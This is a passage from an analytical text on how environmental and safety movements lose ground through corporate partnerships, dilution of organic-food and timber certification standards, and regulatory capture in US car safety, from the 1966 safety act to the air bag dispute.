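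The terms of the agreement with McDonald's protected EDF fairly well. Each side paid its own costs, and EDF took no money from the company. McDonald's could not use EDF's name in advertising without permission, and EDF could go on criticizing the company. Either side could withdraw, and each could publish its own findings if they disagreed. EDF's task force members also had to spend a day working in a restaurant.

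On 1 November 1990 McDonald's announced that it would replace the foam boxes with paper-based wraps, which took up 70 to 90% less space. In April 1991 the task force published 42 further measures, such as smaller napkins and recycled boxes. News reports suggested the plan could cut restaurant waste by about 80%. EDF later reported that over the first ten years the plan cut waste by 30%, avoided 300 million pounds of packaging and saved McDonald's about $6 million a year. These figures come from the partners, and the packaging figure depends on an estimate of what the company would otherwise have used.

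Grassroots activists objected that EDF had arrived at the end of their campaign and taken the credit. Edward Rensi, who ran McDonald's American business, gave them some support when he maintained that foam was environmentally sound but added that "our customers just don't feel good about it". Critics also pointed out that the new wraps were hard to recycle. EDF replied that making the wraps took less energy and caused less pollution than making the boxes, even without recycling. EDF could also fairly say that the campaign against foam had not produced the other 42 measures.

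This was a success by the test for co-optation, since the company met the campaign's main demand and went somewhat further. But the task force assumed that McDonald's would keep selling meals in packaging that people throw away within minutes. *Personal Storytelling in Professionalized Social Movements* (2021) argues that the main risk of professional expertise is that experts, even loyal ones, can turn a movement's political problems into technical ones, which hides the choices the movement has to make. Engineers can settle how to wrap a hamburger, but they can't settle whether a company should be responsible for all the rubbish it creates, and nobody had asked the task force to consider that.

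### Activists inside companies

EDF later sent many people into companies through its Climate Corps, which places graduate students, called fellows, in organizations for ten weeks to find ways of saving energy. Schifeling and Soderstrom, in *Advancing Reform* (2022), studied the 2016 group of 126 fellows at 99 hosts, of which 66 were companies and most of the rest were public agencies, universities and nonprofits. They surveyed the fellows up to three times, conducted 55 interviews and compared each host's original plan with the fellow's final report. They measured success by the number of reforms in the report that had not been in the plan. After exclusions, they analysed 80 fellows, looking for combinations of conditions that reliably went with a high number of added reforms.

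The average fellow added 2.6 reforms, ranging from better lighting to training for suppliers. The most supportive hosts had data, staff and a climate goal, but their support had a drawback because they had also decided what the fellow should do. One fellow thought a city had chosen the wrong carbon target and was unsure whether she was allowed to say so. Henry (a pseudonym) arrived to find that his host had already chosen two narrow tasks for him. He contacted earlier fellows who had done similar work, built a tool that ranked the city's buildings by possible savings, and politely showed his supervisors that they were concentrating on the small ones.

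Fellows with weak support could propose almost anything, but had few allies and little information. Steven met much scepticism at a national health care provider whose website did not contain the word "sustainability". He brought in manufacturers to demonstrate LED lighting and set up a call between his manager and a respected figure at a similar organization, after which the manager became enthusiastic.

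Henry and Steven both relied on EDF's network, Henry to reopen settled questions and Steven to get new ones taken seriously. Outside help mattered less where support was moderate, and fellows there did well by learning how their hosts worked. At a manufacturer where many people doubted that humans were changing the climate, Melanie talked about stewardship and avoiding waste.

These results concern ideas, and the study did not measure emissions. Of the 68 hosts that answered a survey 15 months later, 93% had used at least some of their fellow's recommendations. But another 31 hosts did not answer, and changing a few light bulbs would have counted as using a recommendation. The fellows also dropped more of the originally planned reforms than they completed. All the hosts had volunteered, and EDF paid for part of the research. The Erb Institute's *Insider social change agents can spur action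 on urgent societal issues*, which covers a 2024 research review that Soderstrom co-wrote, reports that changes confined to one department are unlikely to make much difference. This is a further reason for caution, because a fellow seldom reaches more than one or two departments in ten weeks.

### Whether partnerships tame environmental groups

Partnerships of this kind are now common. Schifeling and Soderstrom cite a 2021 study that found about twice as many collaborations as confrontations between large environmental groups and Fortune 500 companies from 2007 to 2012. In *Where are the Radicals?*, Dauvergne sees the spread of such partnerships as a sign that activists have become entangled in the power they used to challenge. His example is WWF, which receives money from Coca-Cola and works closely with it. The head of WWF Canada called the company more important to sustainability than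 the United Nations.

The count does not show whether the deals made the groups more moderate, since companies tend to pick partners that are already moderate. In a 2016 review of movement funding, Catherine Corrigall-Brown warns that funders, including corporations, can steer movements towards less contentious action, but treats the effect of corporate money as still under debate. The review's abstract appears in the University of Wisconsin's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*.

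Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, took about $26 million from people in the natural gas industry, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, the head of Chesapeake Energy. The money paid for a campaign against coal, which competes with gas. During those years the club's national leaders praised gas, while some of its local chapters wanted to fight fracking, the method Chesapeake used to extract it. In 2010 a new director, Michael Brune, refused to take more of the money, and the club went on to campaign against gas as well.

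This is roughly what we would expect if the money had bought some restraint, but it doesn't prove it, because the club changed directors and public alarm about fracking grew at around the same time. The club could afford to refuse because it had hundreds of thousands of members, and in 2011 Michael Bloomberg's foundation gave $50 million to the coal campaign.

EDF's rule against taking money from corporate partners addresses only the most obvious form of this problem. EDF has worked closely with Walmart since the mid-2000s, and the Walton Family Foundation, which heirs of Walmart's founder control, has given EDF tens of millions of dollars. The foundation is legally separate from the company, and much of the money went to work on fisheries and rivers. But an EDF director thinking of attacking Walmart would probably consider where the money came from.

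## Dilution of standards: organic food and certified timber

EDF's work with McDonald's changed one company, but some movements have tried to reach a whole market by writing a standard, a set of requirements that any producer can choose to meet in return for a label. As sales grow, the label becomes more valuable, and companies have more reason to make it easier to earn. Standards dilution occurs when the requirements weaken but the standard keeps its name and reputation.

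Dilution took different forms in organic food and certified timber. The American government took over the organic standard from the groups that had created it. Environmental groups and their allies kept control of a timber standard, but the timber industry launched a competing one.

### Rules that an inspector can check

American organic farmers in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to keep synthetic chemicals out of food and soil. Many also wanted small farms, local sales and decent conditions for farm workers. To turn such values into a standard, a movement first agrees on principles, such as building healthy soil. It then translates each principle into practices, such as rotating crops, and chooses evidence that an inspector can check, such as field maps and fertilizer receipts. A certifier sends an inspector to the farm, usually once a year, and decides whether the farm may use the label.

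The organic movement gives up some of its aims at each step. An inspector can find a pesticide drum in an afternoon but can't easily tell whether the soil has improved. Farm size and wages mostly dropped out of the organic standard early, partly because farmers disagreed about them. Some loss is unavoidable when farmers sell to strangers, who have no reason besides the standard to believe a farmer they have never met. The loss becomes dilution when the requirements for producers keep getting weaker while the label keeps the reputation it gained from the broader aims.

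### From private certifiers to a federal rule

California Certified Organic Farmers began certifying its members in 1973, and groups in other states followed. By the late 1980s their rules differed on matters such as how long a field had to be free of chemicals, which made trade between states difficult. In 1989 a scare over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, raised demand for organic food and led to false organic labels. Organic farmers, consumer groups and environmental groups asked Congress for a national standard, and it passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990, when organic sales were about $1 billion a year.

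The act prohibits synthetic substances in organic farming unless they appear on a National List. A field must go three years without prohibited substances before its crops count as organic. The act also created the National Organic Standards Board, whose 15 members advise the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The USDA cannot add a synthetic substance to the list unless the board recommends it.

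The USDA did not publish a draft rule until December 1997. The draft left open whether organic food could be genetically engineered, irradiated (treated with radiation to kill microbes) or grown with sewage sludge. The department received more than 275,000 comments, a record, and almost all were hostile. In 1998 the agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, conceded all three points. The final rule prohibited these practices and took full effect in October 2002.

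This was a clear victory for a movement whose market had already grown to several billion dollars. But organic companies also opposed the draft, since their customers would have hated it. In later disputes, companies and activists often disagreed.

The final rule also prohibits certifiers, including the groups that invented the standard, from requiring more than the federal rules as a condition of using their own seals. Farmers who wanted a stricter standard had to start an additional label, as some did with the Real Organic Project in 2018.

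### A list of permitted inputs

The National List names the synthetic substances that organic farmers may use, the natural ones they may not, and the nonorganic ingredients that processors may add (USDA, 2026). Such a list is easy to enforce, but a farmer can comply by replacing each forbidden chemical with a permitted one and otherwise farming as before. Researchers call this input substitution.

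Hydroponic growers, who raise vegetables in water with dissolved nutrients instead of soil, are an extreme case. Early organic farmers cared about soil more than almost anything else, and the 1990 act requires farmers to foster its fertility. But some certifiers approved hydroponic growers as long as they used only permitted inputs. In 2017 the standards board voted 8 to 7 against banning hydroponic produce from organic certification. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued the USDA and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022.

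Processed food led to a similar dispute. Arthur Harvey, a blueberry farmer in Maine, argued in court that the act did not allow synthetic ingredients in food labelled organic, and he won on this point in January 2005. The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, lobbied Congress, and by November Congress had amended the act to permit the ingredients. Products on the shelves changed little, so the amendment mainly protected an existing compromise. It also showed that the industry could undo a court victory if it could get the law changed.

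Some substances stay on the list because farmers have nothing better. USDA (2026) board notes record a proposal to keep copper sulfate, which farmers use against fungal diseases, despite its environmental problems, because there was no viable alternative. This is a good reason, but keeping a substance on the list reduces the incentive to develop a substitute. According to NCAT's *USDA Renews 56 Substances Listed for Organic Production* (2026), the latest review renewed 56 entries until 2031, including 24 synthetics for crops and livestock.

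### Lower thresholds

A standard can also become easier to meet without any change in its wording. The 2002 rule required organic hens to have access to the outdoors but set no minimum space. That year the USDA overruled a certifier and let an egg producer in Massachusetts count a roofed porch as outdoor access. Some large producers later kept tens of thousands of hens in barns with porches.

In January 2017, the Obama administration's USDA published a stricter rule. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2018, arguing that the act did not authorize it. The Organic Trade Association sued to save the rule, because many of its members already gave hens more space and disliked competing with farms that didn't. In 2023 the Biden administration issued a similar rule, under which porches do not count as outdoor space. It gave existing egg farms until 2029 to comply with the outdoor space requirements.

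Other thresholds have risen. After small dairy farmers complained about organic dairies with thousands of cows and little grass, the USDA adopted a rule in 2010 that requires organic cows to graze for at least 120 days a year and get at least 30% of their feed from pasture during the grazing season. Large companies could not prevent this, partly because smaller producers had a commercial interest in a strict standard.

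### Seats and votes on the standards board

Congress tried to balance the board by reserving four seats for farmers, three for environmentalists, three for consumer representatives, two for processors and one each for a retailer, a scientist and a certifier. But the agriculture secretary appoints the members. In 2005 the secretary gave a consumer seat to Katrina Heinze, a manager at General Mills. She resigned after protests and later received the scientist's seat. In 2018 Congress amended the act so that an employee of a farming company could hold a farmer's seat.

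Voting rules can matter as much as who holds the board's seats. The board reviews every listed substance every five years. Until 2013, a synthetic substance came off the list unless two-thirds of the board voted to keep it. The USDA then reversed the rule, so a substance now stays on the list unless two-thirds vote to remove it. The change didn't immediately weaken any requirement, but it lets a minority of the board keep a substance on the list, when previously a minority could force one off.

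Even a successful vote may not remove an ingredient. In 2016 the board voted to remove carrageenan, a seaweed extract that thickens drinks and desserts, but the USDA renewed it in 2018. Marchetti (2026), in *Action Alert*, describes a new campaign by the Cornucopia Institute, an organic watchdog, before another board vote. The group cites research that links carrageenan to inflammation, but food regulators in the United States and Europe still permit it, so the health evidence is less settled than the campaign suggests.

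The board has also had trouble meeting on schedule. According to the Cornucopia Institute's *Recap of the Spring 2026 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026), its autumn 2025 meeting was postponed to January 2026, and the next one was so late that people feared it would not happen. The institute's *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026) adds that the USDA's organic programme was short of staff, which could weaken its work against fraud.

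### Did organic farming become conventional?

American organic sales reached $76.6 billion in 2025, according to the Organic Trade Association's *A Data-Driven Look at the Organic Industry’s Next Growth Chapter* (2026). NCAT's *Organic Market Report Shows Strong Growth* (2026) puts food at $70.1 billion of this, or 6.1% of the country's food market.

Ownership became concentrated long before sales reached this level. Philip Howard, a sociologist of the food system, notes that many researchers and activists had expected a national standard to draw in large companies, because it would replace differing state and regional rules. By his count, the United States had 81 independent organic processors in 1995, and about a decade later larger food companies had bought all but 15. General Mills, for example, bought Cascadian Farm, which had begun as a small farm in Washington State.

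Some researchers argue that organic farming has come to resemble the farming it opposed, a process they call conventionalization. Daniel Buck, Christina Getz and Julie Guthman made the argument in a 1997 study of organic vegetables in northern California, and Guthman developed it in *Agrarian Dreams* (2004). She argued that organic food's higher prices attract large growers, who concentrate on profitable crops such as salad greens. The expected profits raise the price of land, so growers have to farm more intensively to pay for it. Competition eventually lowers the prices that attracted them. The standard does little to stop this because it mostly regulates inputs and ignores farm size and labour.

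In a 2010 article, Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard explained how the rules themselves weaken, comparing organic food with fair trade, a private label that promises better terms to farmers in poor countries. In both cases, large companies entered a market that activists had built and then pressed for rules that suited their operations. In organic food, the companies lobbied Congress and the USDA. In fair trade, they could negotiate with the certifiers, who wanted the sales that a large coffee company could bring.

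Guthman's evidence came from California, where land is expensive and large vegetable growers were already powerful. Studies in New Zealand and Canada found less convergence, with small organic farms surviving by selling to different customers. A 2021 government survey counted about 17,400 certified organic farms in the United States, less than 1% of the country's farms.

The rules still forbid synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, nearly all synthetic pesticides, genetically engineered seed, and antibiotics and growth hormones in meat sold as organic. In a 2012 review, Stanford researchers found detectable pesticide residues on 7% of organic produce samples and 38% of conventional ones. So the critics are largely right about who owns organic food and how large the farms have become, but largely wrong about chemicals. Farmers who joined the movement to keep pesticides out of food got much of what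 they wanted, but those who wanted a different farm economy did not.

After several large grain frauds, stricter federal rules have required many importers and traders to obtain certification since March 2024. But Crawford (2026) reports in *What's holding organic back?* that organic producers also face doubts about the label's integrity and competition from "regenerative" products. Federal law does not define "regenerative", so a company can use the word without meeting the organic rules.

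### How forest certification arose

In the late 1980s, environmental groups in Europe and the United States organized boycotts of tropical timber. Retailers responded with green claims, most of which nobody could verify. Tim Synnott, the first executive director of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), took part in early attempts to find a solution. In *Notes on the early years of FSC* (2021), he recalls that many people shared a long-term vision, but their conflicts lasted as long as their alliances.

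In a 2007 article, *Institutional Emergence in an Era of Globalization*, the sociologist Tim Bartley compared two explanations of why certification arose. The market explanation is that responsible companies needed a trustworthy way to distinguish themselves from companies making false claims. The political explanation, which Bartley favoured, is that certification was a settlement of conflicts among companies, campaigners and governments. He tested both on timber and clothing by tracing who proposed certification, who paid for it and which alternatives had failed before it.

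Campaigners sought government action on timber before they turned to private certification. In 1989 Friends of the Earth persuaded Britain to propose work on timber labelling at the International Tropical Timber Organization, an intergovernmental body, but exporting countries resisted. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, environmental groups failed to get a binding forest convention. Bartley (2004) explains in *Certified Globalization* that WWF and others made certification a core project only after this failure. Also in 1992, Austria restricted imports of tropical timber, and other countries challenged the law as a trade barrier. Austria repealed it and gave the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) about $1.2 million from the abandoned programme.

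The market explanation cannot easily account for that money, or for campaigners' work to build a system that companies had not built themselves. It does help explain why some retailers joined. Bartley (2003), in *Certifying Forests and Factories*, gives weight to both campaigns against companies and a political climate that favoured free markets over regulation. But both industries he studied developed certification, so comparing them cannot show why other industries never did.

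Private certification was therefore a second choice for much of the movement, and it had no legal force. A timber company that disliked the FSC's rules could ignore them or support a different label.

### The industry's own label

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) held its founding assembly in Toronto in 1993. A year later the American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). SFI companies at first reported on their own performance, and outside audits came later. *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law* (Meidinger, 2001) found that the SFI's rules partly mimicked the FSC's but favoured industrial forestry.

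The two programmes now describe their governance in similar terms. According to the FSC's *Governance* page, its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, each with a third of the votes. Each chamber's votes are split equally between richer and poorer countries, and organizations hold 90% of the votes within each half. The SFI has an 18-member board with six seats for each of the same three interests. But the FSC's members vote on its policy and elect its board, while the SFI's board approves its standards. The head of a packaging company chairs the SFI's board. The holders of its environmental seats include the heads of conservation groups and of professional societies for foresters and tree specialists.

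Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the two programmes' American rules on 48 issues between 2008 and 2016. These were some of the differences in 2016:

| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Turning forest over to other uses | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally set aside for conservation | Support for conservation programmes |
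| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent | Written policy to respect their rights |
| Wages | Written commitment to legal and prevailing wages | Training on wage rules |

The study distinguished a standard's scope (the subjects it covers) from its prescriptiveness (how many of those subjects carry mandatory requirements). The two programmes covered nearly the same subjects throughout. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC did so faster, and its new requirements were more likely to cost companies money. Some of the SFI's additions may have benefited companies. This helps explain why scholars had disagreed about whether the programmes were converging, since comparing only the subjects covered would have missed the widening gap in mandatory requirements.

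So competition did not produce a race to the bottom in the written rules, at least in those years. It may have led the SFI to make its rules stricter, though the study could not establish this. For example, both programmes began to address carbon emissions in 2010, possibly in response to the same outside pressure.

A rival label can do harm even if the original standard stays strict. Most shoppers cannot tell one green logo from another, and a company that finds the FSC too demanding can switch to the SFI and still call its wood certified. In 2016 the US Green Building Council, whose ratings influence what builders buy, started a pilot scheme that credited SFI wood as well as FSC wood. The SFI covers far more North American forest than the FSC does.

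### Industry votes inside the FSC

The FSC's original constitution gave economic members 25% of the votes, and in 1996 their share rose to a third. They can also block a decision that the other two chambers support. *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, by Earthsight, a campaign group that investigates illegal logging, describes two such cases at the FSC's 2022 assembly. A proposal for mandatory tracing of certified wood won 74% of the total vote but failed because 54% of the economic chamber opposed it. Another proposal would have required companies that advertise an FSC supply-chain certificate to handle some certified wood. It won 69% of the total vote and failed in the same way.

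Industry was not responsible for every concession. The FSC had refused to certify most plantations that replaced natural forest after 1994. In 2022 its members moved the cutoff to 2020, with 90% of the environmental chamber voting in favour. Supporters hoped that companies seeking certification would have to compensate the communities they had harmed and repair some of the damage. The Rainforest Action Network opposed the change because it feared that notorious pulp companies would regain the label before they had improved. The environmental groups that voted for the change accepted a later cutoff in exchange for the prospect of repairs, and whether this counts as dilution depends on whether the companies carry them out.

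At the next assembly, in October 2025, members approved a roadmap for a digital system to check volumes of certified wood. They also voted to replace fixed thresholds for protecting large, undisturbed forests with "outcome-based conservation" (FSC, 2025). This could suit local conditions better, but outcomes are harder to audit than a fixed percentage. Auditors already have a reason to be lenient, because the logging companies choose and pay them. Earthsight says an FSC-commissioned report acknowledged the threat this poses, and that the problem remained unresolved after a 2021 meeting.

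The founders had expected buyers to pay more for certified wood. Mehta, a journalist writing for Reuters Events, reports that a premium proved impossible to obtain. Companies that stay in the FSC therefore do so mainly to keep large customers or protect their reputations, so the movement has less to offer them when it asks for stricter rules.

Studies of the forests themselves have had mixed results. A 2018 study in Mexico found no effect of FSC certification on deforestation. But in 2024 Joeri Zwerts and colleagues compared seven certified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven uncertified ones. Automatic cameras recorded 2.7 times as many of the largest mammals, such as forest elephants, in the certified areas. Certified companies have to close old logging roads and control hunting, which would explain the difference. Companies that were already careful may also have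 been more likely to seek certification, although the researchers matched the areas as closely as they could.

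## Legal obligation and regulatory capture: car and product safety

Law is the strongest commitment a safety movement can win, because the government enforces it even on companies that never agreed to it. A carmaker that leaves out seat belts cannot legally sell the car in the United States, whereas timber certification binds only companies that want the label. But an agency has to write the detailed rules and decide when to punish violations, and the industry will still be talking to that agency years after most campaigners have moved on. This risks regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the industry's interest and away from the public's.

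### What counts as capture

In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein drew on this letter for a general theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought regulatory commissions had a life cycle. Congress creates a commission after a scandal or a long campaign. In its youth, the commission is eager but inexperienced, and the industry's lawyers outmatch it. Its supporters assume they have won and turn to other causes. The mature commission is left alone with the industry and comes to value good relations and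 settled procedure. In old age, it mainly protects the companies it was meant to control, even if nobody has been bribed.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation from the start. A licensing rule, for example, keeps out competitors and raises prices. Each company gains a lot from such a rule, while each customer loses too little to fight it, so politicians supply it in return for votes and money. His theory explains barber licensing better than it explains a safety rule that a whole industry opposes.

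Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

1. what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that the account could turn out to be wrong;
2. that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

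The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as a measure of it.

By this test, industry influence alone does not prove capture. Carmakers know more about cars than anyone else, and a regulator who changes a rule after hearing from their engineers may be correcting a mistake. Showing that a company profited from a decision is not enough either, since almost any decision helps somebody, and motive is even weaker evidence because every regulated industry has one. Olney's letter is good evidence of what one railroad lawyer hoped for, but not of what the commission later did. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, since companies seldom write down their intentions, but they think false alarms are the more common error.

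They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They distinguish the capture that worried Stigler, in which companies obtain rules that keep out rivals, from corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced and which is the main threat to safety movements.

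### The second collision

For the first half of the twentieth century, American road safety meant better roads, stricter policing and more careful drivers. The first people to blame the car were mostly doctors and engineers. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) traces their work back to Hugh DeHaven, who wanted to know how he had survived a plane crash in the First World War. DeHaven studied people who had survived falls from great heights and concluded that a body can withstand enormous forces if something spreads them out. He later led a research project at Cornell's medical school that helped the Indiana police collect crash data. Its 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown from the car. Those killed inside the car mostly died from hitting the doors, the steering assembly or the windshield.

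William Haddon, a public health doctor in New York State, helped turn these findings into a theory. An injury comes from a transfer of energy, and in a car it usually happens in a "second collision", when the occupant strikes the inside of the vehicle. Preventing the second collision doesn't require preventing the crash. Haddon also borrowed a rule of thumb from disease control, that protection works best when people don't have to do anything to get it. This later became the main argument for air bags.

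Carmakers acted on some of the research. They fitted stronger door latches in the mid-1950s, and Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. But some Ford executives thought sales would have been even worse without the campaign, and demand for the optional seat belts had far exceeded what Ford planned for.

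In 1955 the American Medical Association asked for a national body to approve and regulate car construction. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, held hearings the next year, but he did not get a law passed until 1964, and it covered only cars bought by the federal government.

### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 act

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, had been writing about car safety for several years when Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the subject in 1965. Nader helped Ribicoff's staff prepare. At one hearing, Robert Kennedy asked the leaders of General Motors how much the company had spent on safety research the previous year. Television viewers saw them first answer $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion. The company later raised the figure to $193 million.

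Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out near the end of that year. It opened with an attack on General Motors' Corvair and contrasted the crash research of DeHaven and others with the industry's preoccupation with styling. General Motors hired private detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial stake in lawsuits over the Corvair. They also asked about his personal life, his politics and his attitude toward Jews. When the press found out, the company's president, James Roche, had to apologize to Nader in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee. Nader sued, and in 1970 General Motors paid him $425,000, which he put into his campaigning.

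The carmakers dropped their opposition to federal standards in April 1966. Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it that September. The act required the government to set safety standards for every new car and companies to notify buyers of safety defects. The carmakers kept criminal penalties out of the act.

The scandal explains the act's timing better than its content, which doctors had been developing for more than a decade. It also helped that road deaths had climbed from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966, and that carmakers were making large profits, so legislators had little reason to fear that new costs would destroy jobs.

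### From rules to recalls

Haddon was the first head of the new agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970. Its first rules mostly covered particular parts, such as door locks and steering columns, and drew on existing practice. It then planned broader performance standards, which would state how well a car had to protect a crash dummy and leave the method to the manufacturer. The agency intended these standards to force companies to develop technology they would not have pursued on their own.

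Mashaw and Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that by the mid-1980s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had largely given up making safety rules and turned to recalling defective cars. They extended their account in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Their main explanation for the shift is that American courts made rules hard to issue and recalls easy to order. Companies could challenge a rule before anyone had to comply with it, and judges wanted evidence that the technology worked on real roads, which rarely exists before a rule brings the technology into use. The agency lost six of the ten challenges to its rules that courts decided between 1968 and 1978.

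In a recall case, the agency had to show only that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, not that anyone had been hurt. In 1974 Congress made companies pay for recall repairs and gave the agency more power to investigate defects. The White House began to demand cost-benefit analysis of new rules, but never of recalls. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

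This was a poor trade for safety. A 2008 government study attributed only 2.4% of crashes to the vehicle's condition, and some of those involved poor maintenance rather than defects. A recall repairs the defective part, but a crashworthiness rule protects people whatever caused the crash, including their own bad driving.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese told Congress in 2013 that the agency had never really retreated from rulemaking. He argued that it kept issuing a substantial number of rules after its defeats in court, and that those defeats did not cause recalls to rise. By his own count, however, the agency's final rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules changed very little. Standards already in force by 1974, together with later upgrades to two of them, on occupant restraint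 and side impacts, accounted for about 98% of the cost that federal standards added to a 2001 car.

Rulemaking picked up again after 2000, but the new rules mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing. In 2015 ten manufacturers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard by 2022, in an agreement that nobody could enforce in court. The agency's head at the time said such agreements were quicker than rules, which is probably true given how slow rulemaking had become.

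This history only partly fits Bernstein's theory. The agency's supporters did lose interest, and companies did wear it down. Clarence Ditlow, a safety campaigner, reported an industry executive's explanation that carmakers fought even minor proposals because regulators tied up in small things "never get to the big ones". His account suggests that the companies wore the agency down on purpose, although it is secondhand and comes from an opponent. But judges and drivers also weakened the agency, independently of the carmakers.

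### The air bag dispute

Most people did not wear the seat belts that new cars were required to have, so in 1969 the agency proposed to require passive restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. The two main kinds were air bags and automatic belts that wrapped around the occupant when the door closed.

Ford preferred an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, to passive restraints. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opposed the idea. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, complained about safety rules to President Nixon in a taped meeting. The agency then came under political pressure, and its next proposal delayed passive restraints until August 1975 and let carmakers use interlocks in the meantime.

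Most manufacturers chose the interlock for their 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and many complained to Congress. Safety advocates estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned any rule that required or allowed the interlock or a warning buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over future rules on passive restraints. The agency thus took the blame for a device that it had opposed and Ford had promoted. A decade later, its staff still cited the episode as a reason for caution.

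Two transportation secretaries then reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. In 1976 William Coleman found passive restraints feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. His successor, Brock Adams, restored it in 1977, to be phased in over the 1982 to 1984 model years. The agency estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

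As the deadline approached, American carmakers were losing sales and jobs on an unprecedented scale. President Reagan had campaigned on relieving them of regulation, and in October 1981 his administration withdrew the requirement. The agency explained that it had expected air bags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and people who detached them would probably leave them that way. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might achieve almost nothing.

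State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of other insurers challenged the withdrawal, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Byron White (1983) wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* that if detachable belts were useless, the obvious response was to require air bags, which the agency still considered effective. He faulted the agency for not mentioning that option in its explanation. All nine justices agreed on this point. Five of them also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, since an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone detaches it again.

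The Court told the agency to reconsider and give proper reasons, but did not order anyone to install air bags. In *Supreme Court Decision*, Nader welcomed the ruling and quoted White's remark that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag. General Motors accurately called the decision narrow and procedural, but the ruling left the administration without an easy way to drop the rule.

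Elizabeth Dole, the new transportation secretary, issued a compromise in 1984. Carmakers had to phase in passive restraints between the 1987 and 1990 models, with extra credit for air bags. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat belt laws that met certain criteria. Carmakers lobbied the states for laws that would count toward this total. Safety groups also lobbied for belt laws, but wanted them written so that they would not count. Many states passed laws, but too few qualified, so the passive restraint rule survived. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1983 to 88.5% in 2015.

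Meanwhile, air bags were becoming popular. The federal government bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver air bags for its fleet, and several insurers bought more. Newspapers reported on drivers who walked away from terrible crashes. Chrysler, now run by Iacocca, made driver air bags standard across its American-built cars by 1990. In 1991 Congress required front air bags in all new cars by the 1998 model year, and in light trucks a year later.

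Early air bags were also dangerous. They inflated hard enough to protect an adult without a seat belt, as the government's test required. By 2008 they had killed more than 290 people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes. Most of the victims were unbelted or badly positioned. The agency allowed gentler air bags from 1997, and such deaths became rare. Carmakers had warned about this danger for years, so not all of their resistance was obstruction.

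Mannering and Winston (1995) credit the market for air bags, arguing that carmakers offered them because buyers had become willing to pay for them as news of real crashes spread. This explains the rapid growth around 1990 well, but not why a product was ready to sell. General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with air bags in the 1970s and later disbanded its development team. Mashaw and Harfst think that the air bag industry might have disappeared without the prospect of a federal requirement, and that the long delay led to thousands of deaths.

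Carpenter and Moss's test for capture gives a different answer for each setback. The 1971 delay comes closest to capture, because there is a record of executives asking the president for relief and the agency then changing course against its own judgement. The interlock ban wasn't capture, because the anger behind it came from drivers. The industry wanted the 1981 withdrawal, which moved policy away from a law that put safety first, but Reagan had campaigned on deregulation and won. Four justices said in 1983 that a new administration may reasonably reconsider its predecessor's rules. Carpenter and Moss likewise think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have endorsed it. On balance, the agency suffered weak, corrosive capture at times, but much of the rest was an ordinary loss of political support.

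### What the insurers added

Car insurers pay for injuries, so they can save money when crashes do less harm, but they were slow to act on this. Liberty Mutual built two experimental "survival cars" between 1951 and 1961 to show that people could live through a crash at 40 or 50 miles per hour. Carmakers ignored or mocked the cars, and insurers then left car design alone for about a decade. Nader's book criticized insurers for supporting the status quo.

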